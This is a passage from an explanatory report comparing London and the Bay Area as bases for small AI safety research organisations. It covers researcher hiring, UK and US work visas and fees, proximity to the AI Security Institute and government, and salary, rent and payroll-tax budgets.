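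Founders in London also had fewer rivals for researchers than they would have had in the Bay Area, which weakens competition from the labs as a reason to avoid London. In 2022, DeepMind was the main rival in London for this kind of researcher, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a large number of startups were hiring in San Francisco.

AISI changed this from late 2023. It said its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, when Apollo had 15 staff in total. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined AISI in April 2024. Conjecture's co-founder Sid Black also joined. For the independent organisations, AISI was a new, government-funded local employer that could offer researchers unusual influence on policy.

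In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives reasons for leaving lab work that have nothing to do with pay. He thought progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and that experienced technical people were especially scarce in work connected to policy. He had also been uneasy that safety research inside a lab helps speed up AI development, and was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall. Of the many people he consulted about the move, all but one thought AISI the better choice. The post ends by inviting readers to apply, so he had a reason to describe the job favourably. But he did give up a senior position at a lab, and a small organisation could appeal to the same motives.

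There is little evidence that many people in London have left frontier labs for independent work. Two of the three official advisers whom Apollo had appointed by April 2024 had worked at frontier labs, McGrath at DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, but advising is a much smaller commitment than joining. Barnes did leave a lab for independent work, but in Berkeley. Jay Bailey left the government for independent work, moving from AISI to Arcadia Impact, the London nonprofit that runs LASR Labs, according to MATS. A handful of such moves can show that higher pay doesn't settle every decision, but not how often it does.

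Some researchers have instead joined large AI companies or firms based in San Francisco. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, now works at Google DeepMind, although he still teaches and writes material for the course. Liza Tennant took ARENA's fifth course and later became a researcher at DeepMind. By early 2026, Apollo co-founder Sharkey had left for Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, though that need not have meant leaving London. An earlier MATS alumni survey found two former participants working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a new model most of its abilities. The programmes can't ensure that the people they train will stay in safety research, let alone join a small organisation in London.

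MATS's website profiles 13 former participants, of whom three work at Anthropic, one at AISI and nine at smaller organisations. MATS chose whom to feature and may have preferred founders to lab employees, so the proportions among all former participants could be quite different. But the list includes several people who had the skills to join a lab and were working elsewhere.

Competition for researchers has become harsher since the London organisations started. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year. As the American labs enlarge their London offices, researchers who won't move to California have more well-paid jobs to choose from in London, and a small organisation gains less from being there. The hiring argument was therefore probably stronger in 2022 and 2023, when most of the founders chose London, than it would be for a founder now.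 Apollo Research no longer relies on one city for its recruits. In 2026 it advertised every open role in both London and San Francisco, and did not require a formal background in AI safety.

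## Work visas in Britain and the United States

Leahy said that Conjecture could recruit people in Europe who could not come to the United States, and LISA's founders said much the same of researchers in London. Since free movement ended, hiring Europeans has been no easier in London than in Paris or Berlin, though it may be easier than in the United States. Edgewater Legal's *Costs for a small company to sponsor a migrant worker* (2023) listed Europeans among the foreign workers for whom a British company needs a licence.

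EU citizens who were living in Britain by the end of 2020 are one large exception, because they could keep their rights there through the EU Settlement Scheme, according to the IMA's *Statement of changes to the Immigration Rules*. London's new organisations could therefore hire a French or Polish researcher who had come before then to work at a bank, a university or DeepMind as easily as they could hire a Briton. Irish citizens don't need a visa either.

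### The Skilled Worker visa

The usual British work visa for a foreign employee is the Skilled Worker visa. The employer first applies to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for a licence to sponsor workers. A small business or charity pays £611 and usually waits about eight weeks, according to the government's guide *Skilled Worker visa*. The employer then issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record of the job, and the worker has three months to apply for the visa.

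The certificate costs £525, according to Scotland's Migration Service's *Sponsoring workers an overview of fees*. Many employers also owe an immigration skills charge, which is £480 a year for small and charitable sponsors. A ten-person organisation would almost certainly count as small, since a company usually needs to meet only two of three limits: 50 employees, £15 million in turnover and £7.5 million in assets. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Home Office does not let employers pass the licence fee, certificate fee or skills charge on to the worker. The worker pays the visa fee and a health surcharge of £1,035 a year, though the employer may reimburse both.

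The job must also pay at least £41,700 a year or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. For a software developer the going rate is £54,700, according to the law firm Reiss Edwards. According to *Salaries Requirements Review Report Jan 2026* (2026), a government review, the going rate is the occupation's median pay and stops employers from underpaying foreign staff, while the general minimum of £41,700 limits the immigration of people who would contribute less to public finances. The review also found that large shares of sponsored workers earn well above both thresholds.

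Someone with a relevant doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can qualify for a Skilled Worker visa with a salary of 80 per cent of the going rate, if the occupation is on the government's list for the discount and the job pays at least £33,400. For a software developer, the discounted rate is £43,760. According to the government's page on *Skilled Worker visa* discounts, holders of foreign doctorates must also have Ecctis, a qualifications agency, confirm that theirs is equivalent to a British one.

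AI safety research does not clearly match any one occupation on the government's list, and the choice of occupation code affects the cost of sponsorship. Employers pay the skills charge when they sponsor software developers but not when they sponsor "other researchers, unspecified discipline", according to *UK visa sponsorship for employers*. The code must match the actual work, but the exempt code may well be right for a researcher who mostly designs experiments and writes papers.

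New applicants have also needed upper-intermediate (B2) English since 8 January 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Changes to the Immigration Rules December 2025* (2025). Few AI researchers would find that difficult.

### British visas that need no sponsor

Two other British visas require nothing from the employer, so an organisation can hire people who hold them before it has a licence.

The Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in research, technology and the arts. An applicant normally needs the endorsement of a recognised body, such as the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. The endorsement costs £561 and the visa another £205, according to the April 2026 fee table from the Home Office (2026). The visa has no minimum salary or language test. Holders can work for themselves, which makes this the most useful British visa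 for founding an organisation. Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration Update* (2026) reports new openings on the route for academics and researchers.

The High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates of highly ranked universities outside Britain. It lasts two years, or three for those with a doctorate, and requires no job offer. The fee is £880, according to Mondaq's *UK visa and immigration fee changes from 8 April 2026*. Its main limitation is that the list of eligible universities excludes most of the world's institutions, including many good ones. Holders can't extend the visa and must switch to another one to stay longer.

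These fees date from April 2026. UK Visas and Immigration's *UK visa fees* (2014, since updated) includes a newer table for 8 October 2026, so some amounts may have changed slightly.

### A longer wait for permanent residence

Skilled workers in Britain have usually been able to apply for permanent residence (settlement) after five years. On 2 November 2026 the government announced that the default wait would become ten years. People earning more than £50,271 will still qualify after five years and the highest earners after three, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary unveils new rules for migrants settling in the UK* (2026). The government plans to publish the first of the new rules in December 2026 and bring them into force in January 2027, according to Right to Remain's *Making sense of the government’s earned settlement plans* (2026).

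This gives the doctoral discount a drawback for small organisations. A software developer with a doctorate can get a visa on £43,760, but will wait ten years to settle unless their pay rises. On the full going rate of £54,700, they could settle after five. A nonprofit that uses the discount to save money therefore offers less security as well as a lower salary.

The new rules apply to anyone who has not settled by the time they take effect, including people who moved to Britain expecting a five-year wait. The government delayed its decision for months, and in November the chair of the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee wrote that many of those affected could not make major life decisions, according to the committee's *Routes to Settlement* (2026). The original plans would also have set the wait for a researcher's spouse separately, based on the spouse's own circumstances. Salmon reported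 in *How earned settlement will affect UK research* (2026) that the government had since softened some of its harsher proposals, but expected the new rules to affect how attractive Britain is to foreign researchers. The final plan, the Home Office's *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement* (2026), promises to help families settle together.

An application for settlement costs £3,226, according to Forsters' *Upcoming changes to Home Office fees from 8 April 2026* (2026).

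### The H-1B lottery and the nonprofit exemption

The main American visa for skilled employees is the H-1B. It is for jobs that require specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree, and it lasts three years and can be extended for three more. Congress allows 65,000 a year, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026), plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities.

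Far more people want these visas than can have them, so the government holds a lottery. Employers register their candidates in March, and those who win can start work on 1 October. In 2022 and 2023, roughly one registration in four succeeded. The odds improved to about one in three in 2025, and since early 2026 the government has given candidates for better-paid jobs more entries in the draw.

Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can skip the lottery and apply at any time of year. Since January 2025, a nonprofit has counted as a research organisation if research is one of its fundamental activities, whereas before it had to be engaged primarily in research.

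This exemption is important for AI safety because many of the field's organisations are research nonprofits. Redwood Research, FAR AI and METR could plausibly use it in Berkeley. Conjecture, a venture-backed company, could not have used it. Apollo might have qualified in 2023, because its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, is a research nonprofit and would have been the legal employer. Apollo became a for-profit public benefit corporation in 2026, so it presumably now has to enter the lottery for its San Francisco staff. BlueDot and ControlAI, which mainly teach and campaign, would have had a weaker claim.

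The visa lottery was less of an obstacle for AI safety nonprofits than for ordinary startups. But a new nonprofit would still have had to show the immigration service that it was tax-exempt and did research, which is harder with no publications and only a few months of accounts.

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with certain new H-1B petitions, the applications employers file for foreign recruits. Employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000, depending on their size, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Upholds Trump’s $100,000 Fee for H-1B Visas* (2025).

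The $100,000 H-1B fee applied to people who would collect their visas at a consulate abroad, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). It did not apply to people already in the United States on student visas. A recruit from Tübingen would therefore have cost an employer $100,000 more than an equally good one finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Nonprofits that were exempt from the visa lottery had no general exemption from the fee.

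Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, and the appeals court there agreed to expedite the appeal, according to National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). A coalition of 20 states won a separate case in Massachusetts. On 24 July 2026 the appeals court in Boston refused to revive the fee while the government appealed, according to CUPA-HR's *Appeals Court Keeps H-1B Fee Blocked During Ongoing Appeals Process*. The judges thought the government was unlikely to succeed.

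Trump extended the fee in September 2026, even though the government could not collect it. The Boston court was still reviewing the case, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reported that the extension runs to 21 September 2027 and that a separate order calls for closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreigners, particularly those accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B visas. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) described the measures as further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

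An employer making an offer now does not owe the $100,000, but that could change. Few grants would cover it, so the uncertainty alone could lead a ten-person nonprofit to rule out a candidate.

### The O-1 and J-1 visas

The O-1 visa is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual cap or lottery. Any American employer can apply for one, including a small new nonprofit. A scientist who hasn't won a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, such as publishing research, judging other people's work, making important original contributions or earning a high salary. The visa is less rare than the phrase "extraordinary ability" suggests, and a researcher with several well-cited papers who reviews for the main machine-learning conferences may have a reasonable case. Someone who has just finished a doctorate often won't. The application also takes a lot of a lawyer's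 time.

The J-1 is for exchange visitors, including visiting scholars and trainees. The State Department must approve sponsors, most of which are universities or specialised exchange bodies, so a new nonprofit would normally have to work through one of them. The J-1 suits a fixed period of training or research better than a permanent job, and some holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B.

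The United States has separate work visas for Canadians and Australians, so they rarely need to enter the H-1B lottery. Leahy's point about recruits who could not come to the United States therefore applies less well to them than to Germans and Indians.

### Hiring a German researcher in each city

Suppose a German finishes a machine-learning doctorate in Germany in December 2026 and gets an offer from a ten-person research nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone.

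In London, the employer would pay £611 for the licence, £525 for the certificate and £1,440 for three years of the skills charge. The researcher's visa would cost £819 and the health surcharge £3,105. The total is £6,500, or £5,060 if the job falls under a research code exempt from the skills charge. The next foreign recruit would cost £611 less, because the employer would already have its licence.

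The official fees would probably be lower in the Bay Area, but the researcher might not get a visa. If the employer had to use the lottery, it would register in March 2027 and the researcher could not start until October. If the odds were one in four, as in 2022 and 2023, an employer that entered two years in a row would have about a 44 per cent chance of success.

| Route | Official fees | Likely wait after the offer | Main risk |
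|---|---|---|---|
| London, Skilled Worker | £5,060 to £6,500 for three years | About three months, or one if the employer has a licence | The employer's first licence application |
| London, Global Talent | £3,871 for three years | Two to three months | Endorsement, which is uncertain for a new graduate |
| London, High Potential Individual | £3,985 for three years | About a month | The university may not be on the list |
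| Bay Area, H-1B with lottery | Roughly $2,000 to $5,000 | About ten months | Losing the lottery |
| Bay Area, H-1B without lottery | At most about the same | Two to four months | Proving that the employer qualifies |
| Bay Area, O-1 | A few thousand dollars, plus substantial legal costs | Two to four months | Too short a record of achievement |
| Berlin | None | None | None |

The waits are estimates, and the American ones assume that the employer pays extra for a fast decision. The costs are not quite comparable because nearly half of the London total is the health surcharge, which gives the researcher access to the National Health Service, whereas an American employer would normally buy private health insurance.

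The chance of refusal is harder to estimate. The American immigration service has recently refused only a few per cent of petitions for new H-1B workers, so an employer that avoids the lottery escapes most of the risk. Britain's Skilled Worker visa has fixed requirements that an employer can check in advance, so refusal is unlikely if the salary, occupation code and documents are in order. Getting the sponsor licence is less certain, because the Home Office wants evidence that a new employer is genuine and can keep proper records.

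So visas gave London a big advantage over the Bay Area for employers that would have depended on the US lottery, but a fairly small one for research nonprofits that wouldn't have. In 2022, Hobbhahn thought skilled workers could probably move between rich countries fairly easily. At least for nonprofits, that view was more reasonable than it would seem from the lottery odds.

### What LISA, MATS and Apollo did

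Fox and colleagues wrote that training programmes ran in London partly because British immigration rules were easier, but they did not say which rules they meant. They probably didn't mean the Skilled Worker visa, since organisers don't get a sponsor licence for a five-week course. The rules for short stays seem more likely. People of many nationalities can visit Britain without a visa for up to six months, but the United States for only 90 days. Neither country lets visitors take ordinary jobs.

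The way MATS divided its programme fits this reading. Its main course lasts ten to twelve weeks, which is less than 90 days. The extension, which took desks at LISA, lasts at least six months. This evidence is circumstantial, though, because MATS could have had other reasons to put the extension in London.

MATS also found a way to bring foreigners to California. *MATS Autumn 2026* (2026), a listing for its ten-week autumn round, includes J-1 support for participants in Berkeley. The J-1 was designed for programmes much like this one, which is established and has a fixed length, so a new organisation hiring permanent staff could not easily have done the same.

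LISA offers its members immigration support to make the British system less of a burden, and when it was announced, it planned to act as the legal employer for some of them. For a researcher with a grant but no organisation, that could matter more than any difference in visa fees.

Apollo sponsors visas in both of its cities. According to Apollo Research's *Evals Software Engineer*, a 2025 advertisement for a job in London, the person hired might also receive an AI Futures Grant, a British government payment of up to £10,000 towards the cost of moving to Britain. The full grant would cover the German researcher's visa fee and health surcharge, which total £3,924, and leave about £6,000 for travel and other moving costs. Apollo aimed for the new employee to start two to three months after the first interview. An employer with a British licence can usually hire someone from abroad that quickly,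 but one that depends on the H-1B lottery usually can't.

By 2026, Apollo Research was offering visa sponsorship for every open role in London and San Francisco, so problems with the H-1B had not deterred it from hiring foreigners in California. It could also send a recruit who lost the H-1B lottery to London, which an organisation with only a Bay Area office could not do.

### The rules when the founders chose London

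The $100,000 fee, the later American orders and the British relocation grants all came too late to influence Conjecture in 2022 or Apollo, BlueDot, LISA and ControlAI in 2023. A founder choosing between the two countries in those years would have compared one-in-four odds in the H-1B lottery with a British system that was cheaper than it is today.

In early 2023 a small British employer paid £536 for a licence and £364 a year for the skills charge, according to Edgewater Legal. The general salary minimum was £26,200 until April 2024, when it rose to £38,700, according to Kingsley Napley's *How much higher will the new Skilled Worker going rates be?* (2024). *Immigration fees* (McKinney and Kirk-Wade, 2026) reports that visa fees rose by 15 to 35 per cent in October 2023 and the health surcharge by 66 per cent in February 2024. The fee for a sponsorship certificate rose by 120 per cent in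 2025. Nearly all these increases came after the founders had chosen London.

The High Potential Individual visa opened in May 2022, two months after Conjecture's founders registered their company. The government had announced the visa the year before, so the founders could have expected it, but none of them appears to have mentioned it.

Of the London organisations, Conjecture has the strongest evidence that visas influenced its choice. As a for-profit company, it could not use the nonprofit exemption. It wanted to hire quickly from an online collective with members in many countries, and Leahy said that some recruits could not come to the United States. The evidence is weakest for BlueDot, which was already in Britain. Apollo's German co-founder and its other European staff chose London even though Berlin would have been the simplest choice for them.

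## Being near Whitehall and the AI Security Institute

British politics, unlike visa rules, might explain why Apollo's European staff preferred London to Berlin. In 2023 Britain built the first team inside a G7 government that could assess the risks of the most advanced AI models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. An organisation that wanted to advise that team or influence the rules that followed from its work had a good reason to be in the same city.

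LISA's founders pointed out that officials and researchers in London were within 30 minutes of one another. AISI works in a building on Parliament Square, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Apollo's first office was a short Tube ride away in Whitechapel. A researcher in London can meet an official in the morning and be back at work by lunch, while one in Berkeley has to fly across the country to see an official in Washington. Being close also makes secondments easier, because staff lent to a government department for a few months don't have to move house.

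A small organisation may also have more influence on a mid-sized government than on a very large one. When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, he recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Apollo had launched with eight people that May. A department with so little expertise needs outside help, so a few people who can explain how a model might deceive its testers could get a hearing there. In Washington they would have to compete with the AI companies' lobbyists and many established think tanks. Britain has less power over AI than the United States, but a small group may still achieve more there if it has a better chance of persuading the government.

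### What the government did and when

| Date | British government | London organisations |
|---|---|---|
| March and April 2022 | | Conjecture registers as a company, then announces itself |
| March 2023 | Announces a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT | |
| 24 April 2023 | Gives the taskforce £100 million | |
| May 2023 | | Apollo announces itself |
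| 18 June 2023 | Appoints Hogarth as chair and makes safety research a key focus | LISA's founders register their company the next day |
| September 2023 | Renames the group the Frontier AI Taskforce | LISA opens |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Hosts the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turns the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute | |
| May 2024 | Announces a San Francisco office for the institute | |
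| February 2025 | Renames it the AI Security Institute | |

All the organisations discussed here were in London or had registered a company before the institute existed, except possibly ControlAI, whose exact starting date in 2023 is less clear. The institute therefore could not have drawn the others to the city, though it could have kept them there. The taskforce and the summit are more plausible attractions, at least for organisations that started after spring 2023.

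The taskforce came too late to influence Conjecture. It might have influenced Apollo, which launched two months after the March announcement, but it was not yet mainly about safety. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* mainly emphasised economic growth, British-controlled AI capabilities and better public services. The first projects were to be public-sector pilots. The government did promise to make Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and the taskforce would report directly to the prime minister, which might have encouraged an optimistic founder. But a founder who wanted to study deceptive AI would have found little in the announcement on that subject.

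The UK government changed its emphasis on 18 June, when it announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that safety research would be a priority in the months before the summit. It also reported that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. LISA's founders registered their company the next day, and could well have expected that being near the government would become useful.

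Of these organisations, ControlAI best fits the argument that founders chose London to be near government, because its work is political and Parliament is there. But its founder already worked in London, at Conjecture, so he would not have needed a reason to move there. BlueDot might also have found it useful to be near officials, but it has not given that as a reason for choosing London.

The researchers may also have influenced the government. The June announcement listed British leadership in AI safety among the strengths the taskforce could build on. Without DeepMind and the safety researchers in London, ministers might have found it harder to recruit a team, or might not have thought of starting one.

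Apollo and the AI company Faculty are both older than AISI and the Bletchley summit, so AISI can't be the reason they started in London, though it may have helped them grow. Faculty's chief executive had already welcomed the taskforce's funding in April 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless names both companies as examples of an ecosystem that emerged around AISI and the summit.

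### What AISI's growth changed

Since then, AISI has become much larger than any of the independent organisations near it. It now reports over 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many as in May 2024, and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years' funding at the existing rate. The Star reported that AISI's American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. At the exchange rate used in that article, AISI's annual budget is almost nine times as large.

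The main benefit for a London organisation is probably an expert audience. An evaluator can show a new test to people who run similar tests on unreleased models and who can take the result to ministers. AISI's connection to the prime minister was unusually direct until the end of September 2026 because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

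AISI also brings researchers to London who might not otherwise have come. Xander Davies, an American who leads an AISI team that tries to break models' safeguards, moved to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Foreign researchers who visit the institute can give a talk or meet collaborators at LISA on the same trip. Ten other governments have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and their staff also have a reason to visit AISI.

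Grants are a weaker reason to be nearby. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme offering up to £200,000 per project. That could pay for a couple of researchers for a year, but it is small beside the institute's own budget. AISI says its grants, which total more than £15 million, are a way to speed up research around the world, so an organisation may not have to be in Britain to benefit.

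AISI's growth has also made it a stronger competitor for researchers, and it can offer them access to government that a small nonprofit can't match. Its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promised "direct lines to No. 10".

A less obvious drawback is that the government now needs outside groups less for basic advice. In June 2023 an outside group could be useful simply because the department had almost no AI researchers. The government now has more than 100 technical staff, who can better judge the work of outsiders, and a new organisation has to offer something that AISI doesn't already do. This may suit a specialist like Apollo, but a founder hoping to become the government's main source of expertise would have needed to start about three years ago.

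### Working with the British government from Berkeley

Some organisations worked with the British government without being in London. ARC Evals, Apollo's counterpart in Berkeley, was an early partner of the taskforce, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, was another. Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, while running ARC Evals' parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center.

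ARC Evals was already well known for testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the taskforce needed people with that experience wherever they lived. A newer group in California might have found it harder to get the government's attention, but Apollo got it quickly. Five months after Apollo's launch, Prospect reported that Hobbhahn would attend the Bletchley summit alongside company heads, diplomats and Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, and argue for stronger regulation. His invitation suggests that the government took Apollo seriously while it was still small. It is harder to judge whether being in Whitechapel helped, since the summit was international and Apollo studied deceptive behaviour, one of the taskforce's subjects. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) lists deceptive behaviour with biosecurity and cybersecurity among the areas covered by the taskforce's 11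 partners.

AISI itself announced a San Francisco office on 20 May 2024, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*, less than seven months after its launch. AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave three aims: to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and engage more with other AI researchers. AISI planned to recruit a technical team there under a research director while its main office in London kept growing, according to TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* (2024).

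AISI's leaders evidently thought that the Bay Area had researchers whom they could not easily hire or work with from London. This weakens the claim that an organisation has to be in London to deal with AISI, because AISI was prepared to travel. But its leaders may still have thought London was the right choice. Their London headquarters could already recruit there, so a second office was most useful somewhere else, and that office could not replace a headquarters near ministers.

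People who have worked closely with the British government don't always stay near it either. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is now founding an AI startup in San Francisco, according to CEPA, an American think tank that interviewed him. Leung, who remains AISI's vice-chair, has arranged a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

### British influence over American companies

An organisation with excellent access to British officials may still change little if those officials can't influence the companies that build advanced AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of these companies are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. It added that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to let AISI test their models or act on its findings.

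A White House request in September 2026 showed how fragile this arrangement was. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "because they're American companies". The Trump administration wanted to ensure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treated the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer take its access for granted.

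For a founder who mainly wants to change what OpenAI or Anthropic does, this is a strong argument for being near Washington or the companies themselves. Apollo later added an office in Washington.

Still, voluntary cooperation has produced results. CEPA reported that before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, which the company had judged too dangerous to release. AISI published its findings within a week.

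Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, gave other examples in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote before leaving for the Bay Area. In his first few days at AISI, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He had often seen technical research inform important policy decisions, mostly out of public view. This post, too, was partly a recruitment pitch, but Irving admitted that some of AISI's work was good simply because AISI was an independent research organisation full of talented people. That kind of work doesn't depend on being near Whitehall.

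AISI's influence on the prime minister is easier to see. On 29 November 2026 it sent Andy Burnham a letter warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and set out four principles for AI safety, including checks on developers by independent experts, who might work inside the labs. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report, published 12 days earlier. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

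Founders have reason to want to be near a government that changes its position this quickly. But AISI deserves most of the credit here, and nothing in the exchange links a principle to an independent London organisation. Burnham had also spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that weekend. The head of a large San Francisco company can reach a British prime minister without being based in London, but a ten-person nonprofit usually has to start with officials and advisers, and it will meet more of them in London.

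Government contracts could give evaluators a firmer reason to be in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical national infrastructure, will require testing by British firms, and that AISI should help set the standard. If the government agreed, an evaluator would need a British company to bid for that work, though it could still put many of its researchers in California.

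## Salaries, rent, grants and venture capital

Several AI safety organisations already raise donations and investment in one place and spend them in another. An evaluator that won British contracts but kept its researchers in California would do much the same with its contract income. The cost of operating in a city is therefore a separate question from how much an organisation can raise there, and London could be the better place to employ people even if every donor lived in San Francisco.

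### Pay for the same job in both cities

Apollo Research hires for the same jobs in San Francisco and London. In 2026 its *Research Scientist (Control)* listing offered $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco and £136,000 to £258,000 in London. The London range is about $184,000 to $348,000 at $1.35 to the pound, the rate implied by an earlier Apollo listing on Effective Altruism's jobs board, so the San Francisco pay is roughly 11 per cent higher.

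Anthropic doesn't seem to pay more in San Francisco than in London. In early 2026 it advertised a San Francisco job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, at $350,000 to $500,000. By the middle of the year it was offering £260,000 to £370,000 for the matching job in London, which is almost exactly the same in dollars. An older advertisement for the London job gave a range of £250,000 to £270,000, so the top of the range has risen by £100,000.

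The lowest salary in Anthropic's London range is slightly above the highest in Apollo's, while in San Francisco the two ranges overlap. The midpoint of Anthropic's range is 60 per cent above Apollo's in London and 44 per cent above it in San Francisco. On these figures, a small organisation has more trouble matching a frontier lab's pay in London than in San Francisco. But a researcher in London may not be able to get Anthropic's salary, because this team gave priority to growing its San Francisco hub and was hiring in London only when it found an unusually strong candidate.

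Apollo Research's earlier advertisement for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* gave a single salary range of £100,000 to £200,000 for both offices. The bottom of the London range has since risen by 36 per cent and the top by 29 per cent, and Apollo says it will raise salaries meaningfully again soon. It also offers equity, meals on workdays and relocation support in both cities.

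### Rent for homes and offices

Housing is more expensive in San Francisco than in London. By late 2025, a typical one-bedroom flat in San Francisco cost around $3,500 a month, while the average private rent in London, for homes of all sizes, was about £2,250 ($3,040). London rents are still high, and Hobbhahn and his co-authors called both places expensive in 2022.

Many people who worked on AI safety in the Bay Area lived in Berkeley, where they could save money by sharing a house or flat, commonly among three to nine people. In the summer of 2022, a private room within a 15-minute walk of the town centre usually cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and half of a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. A room in a shared London flat cost roughly £900 a month that year, though central ones cost more. A young researcher on a small grant could live on less in London and was less likely to have to share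 a bedroom.

Office space, however, is cheaper in San Francisco. Landlords there were asking an average of about $70 per square foot a year in 2025, when around a third of the city's office space stood empty after the pandemic. That price normally includes property tax and running costs. In and around the City of London, a good modern office cost about £70 per square foot, plus £40 or more for service charges and business rates (the property tax on commercial premises). Expanding AI companies have since filled some of San Francisco's empty space, so its price advantage may be shrinking.

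Neither price matters much to an organisation that gets a place in a shared office. LISA offered such places in London from September 2023. Berkeley had two shared offices in 2022, Lightcone and Constellation. Both provided meals, but they were selective and had little room. In March 2023, two months before Apollo launched, Lightcone announced that it was closing its office.

### A budget for ten researchers

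Employers pay much higher payroll taxes on these salaries in Britain. A British employer pays 15 per cent of everything an employee earns above £5,000 a year, with no upper limit, though most employers can deduct a £10,500 allowance from their total bill. An American employer pays 6.2 per cent for Social Security, but only on the first $184,500 of salary in 2026, and 1.45 per cent of the whole salary for Medicare. California adds a few hundred dollars per employee. For someone in the middle of Apollo's range, the tax is £28,800 in London and about $16,100 (£11,900) in San Francisco.

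The budget below assumes ten researchers, each paid that midpoint salary (£197,000 in London or $294,500 in San Francisco) and each with 100 square feet of office space. The health insurance figures are rough estimates.

| Annual cost | London | London in dollars | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £1,970,000 | $2,660,000 | $2,945,000 |
| Employer's payroll taxes | £277,500 | $375,000 | $161,000 |
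| Compulsory pension contributions | £13,000 | $18,000 | None |
| Health insurance | £15,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Office | £115,000 | $155,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | £2.39 million | $3.23 million | $3.30 million |

The two teams cost almost the same. London's salaries are $285,000 lower, but its payroll taxes are $214,000 higher, and its more expensive office more than cancels the remaining saving. London is 2 per cent cheaper overall only because health insurance costs about $100,000 less there, and that difference is well within the error of the estimates. If salaries in both cities were half as high, as they might be at a poorer nonprofit, London would be about 5 per cent cheaper. Visa fees of a few thousand pounds for each foreign recruit make little difference.

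An employer that paid the same salaries in London and the Bay Area, as Anthropic does, would spend more in London because payroll taxes are higher there. The difference is about $45,000 a year for a researcher in the middle of Anthropic's salary range.

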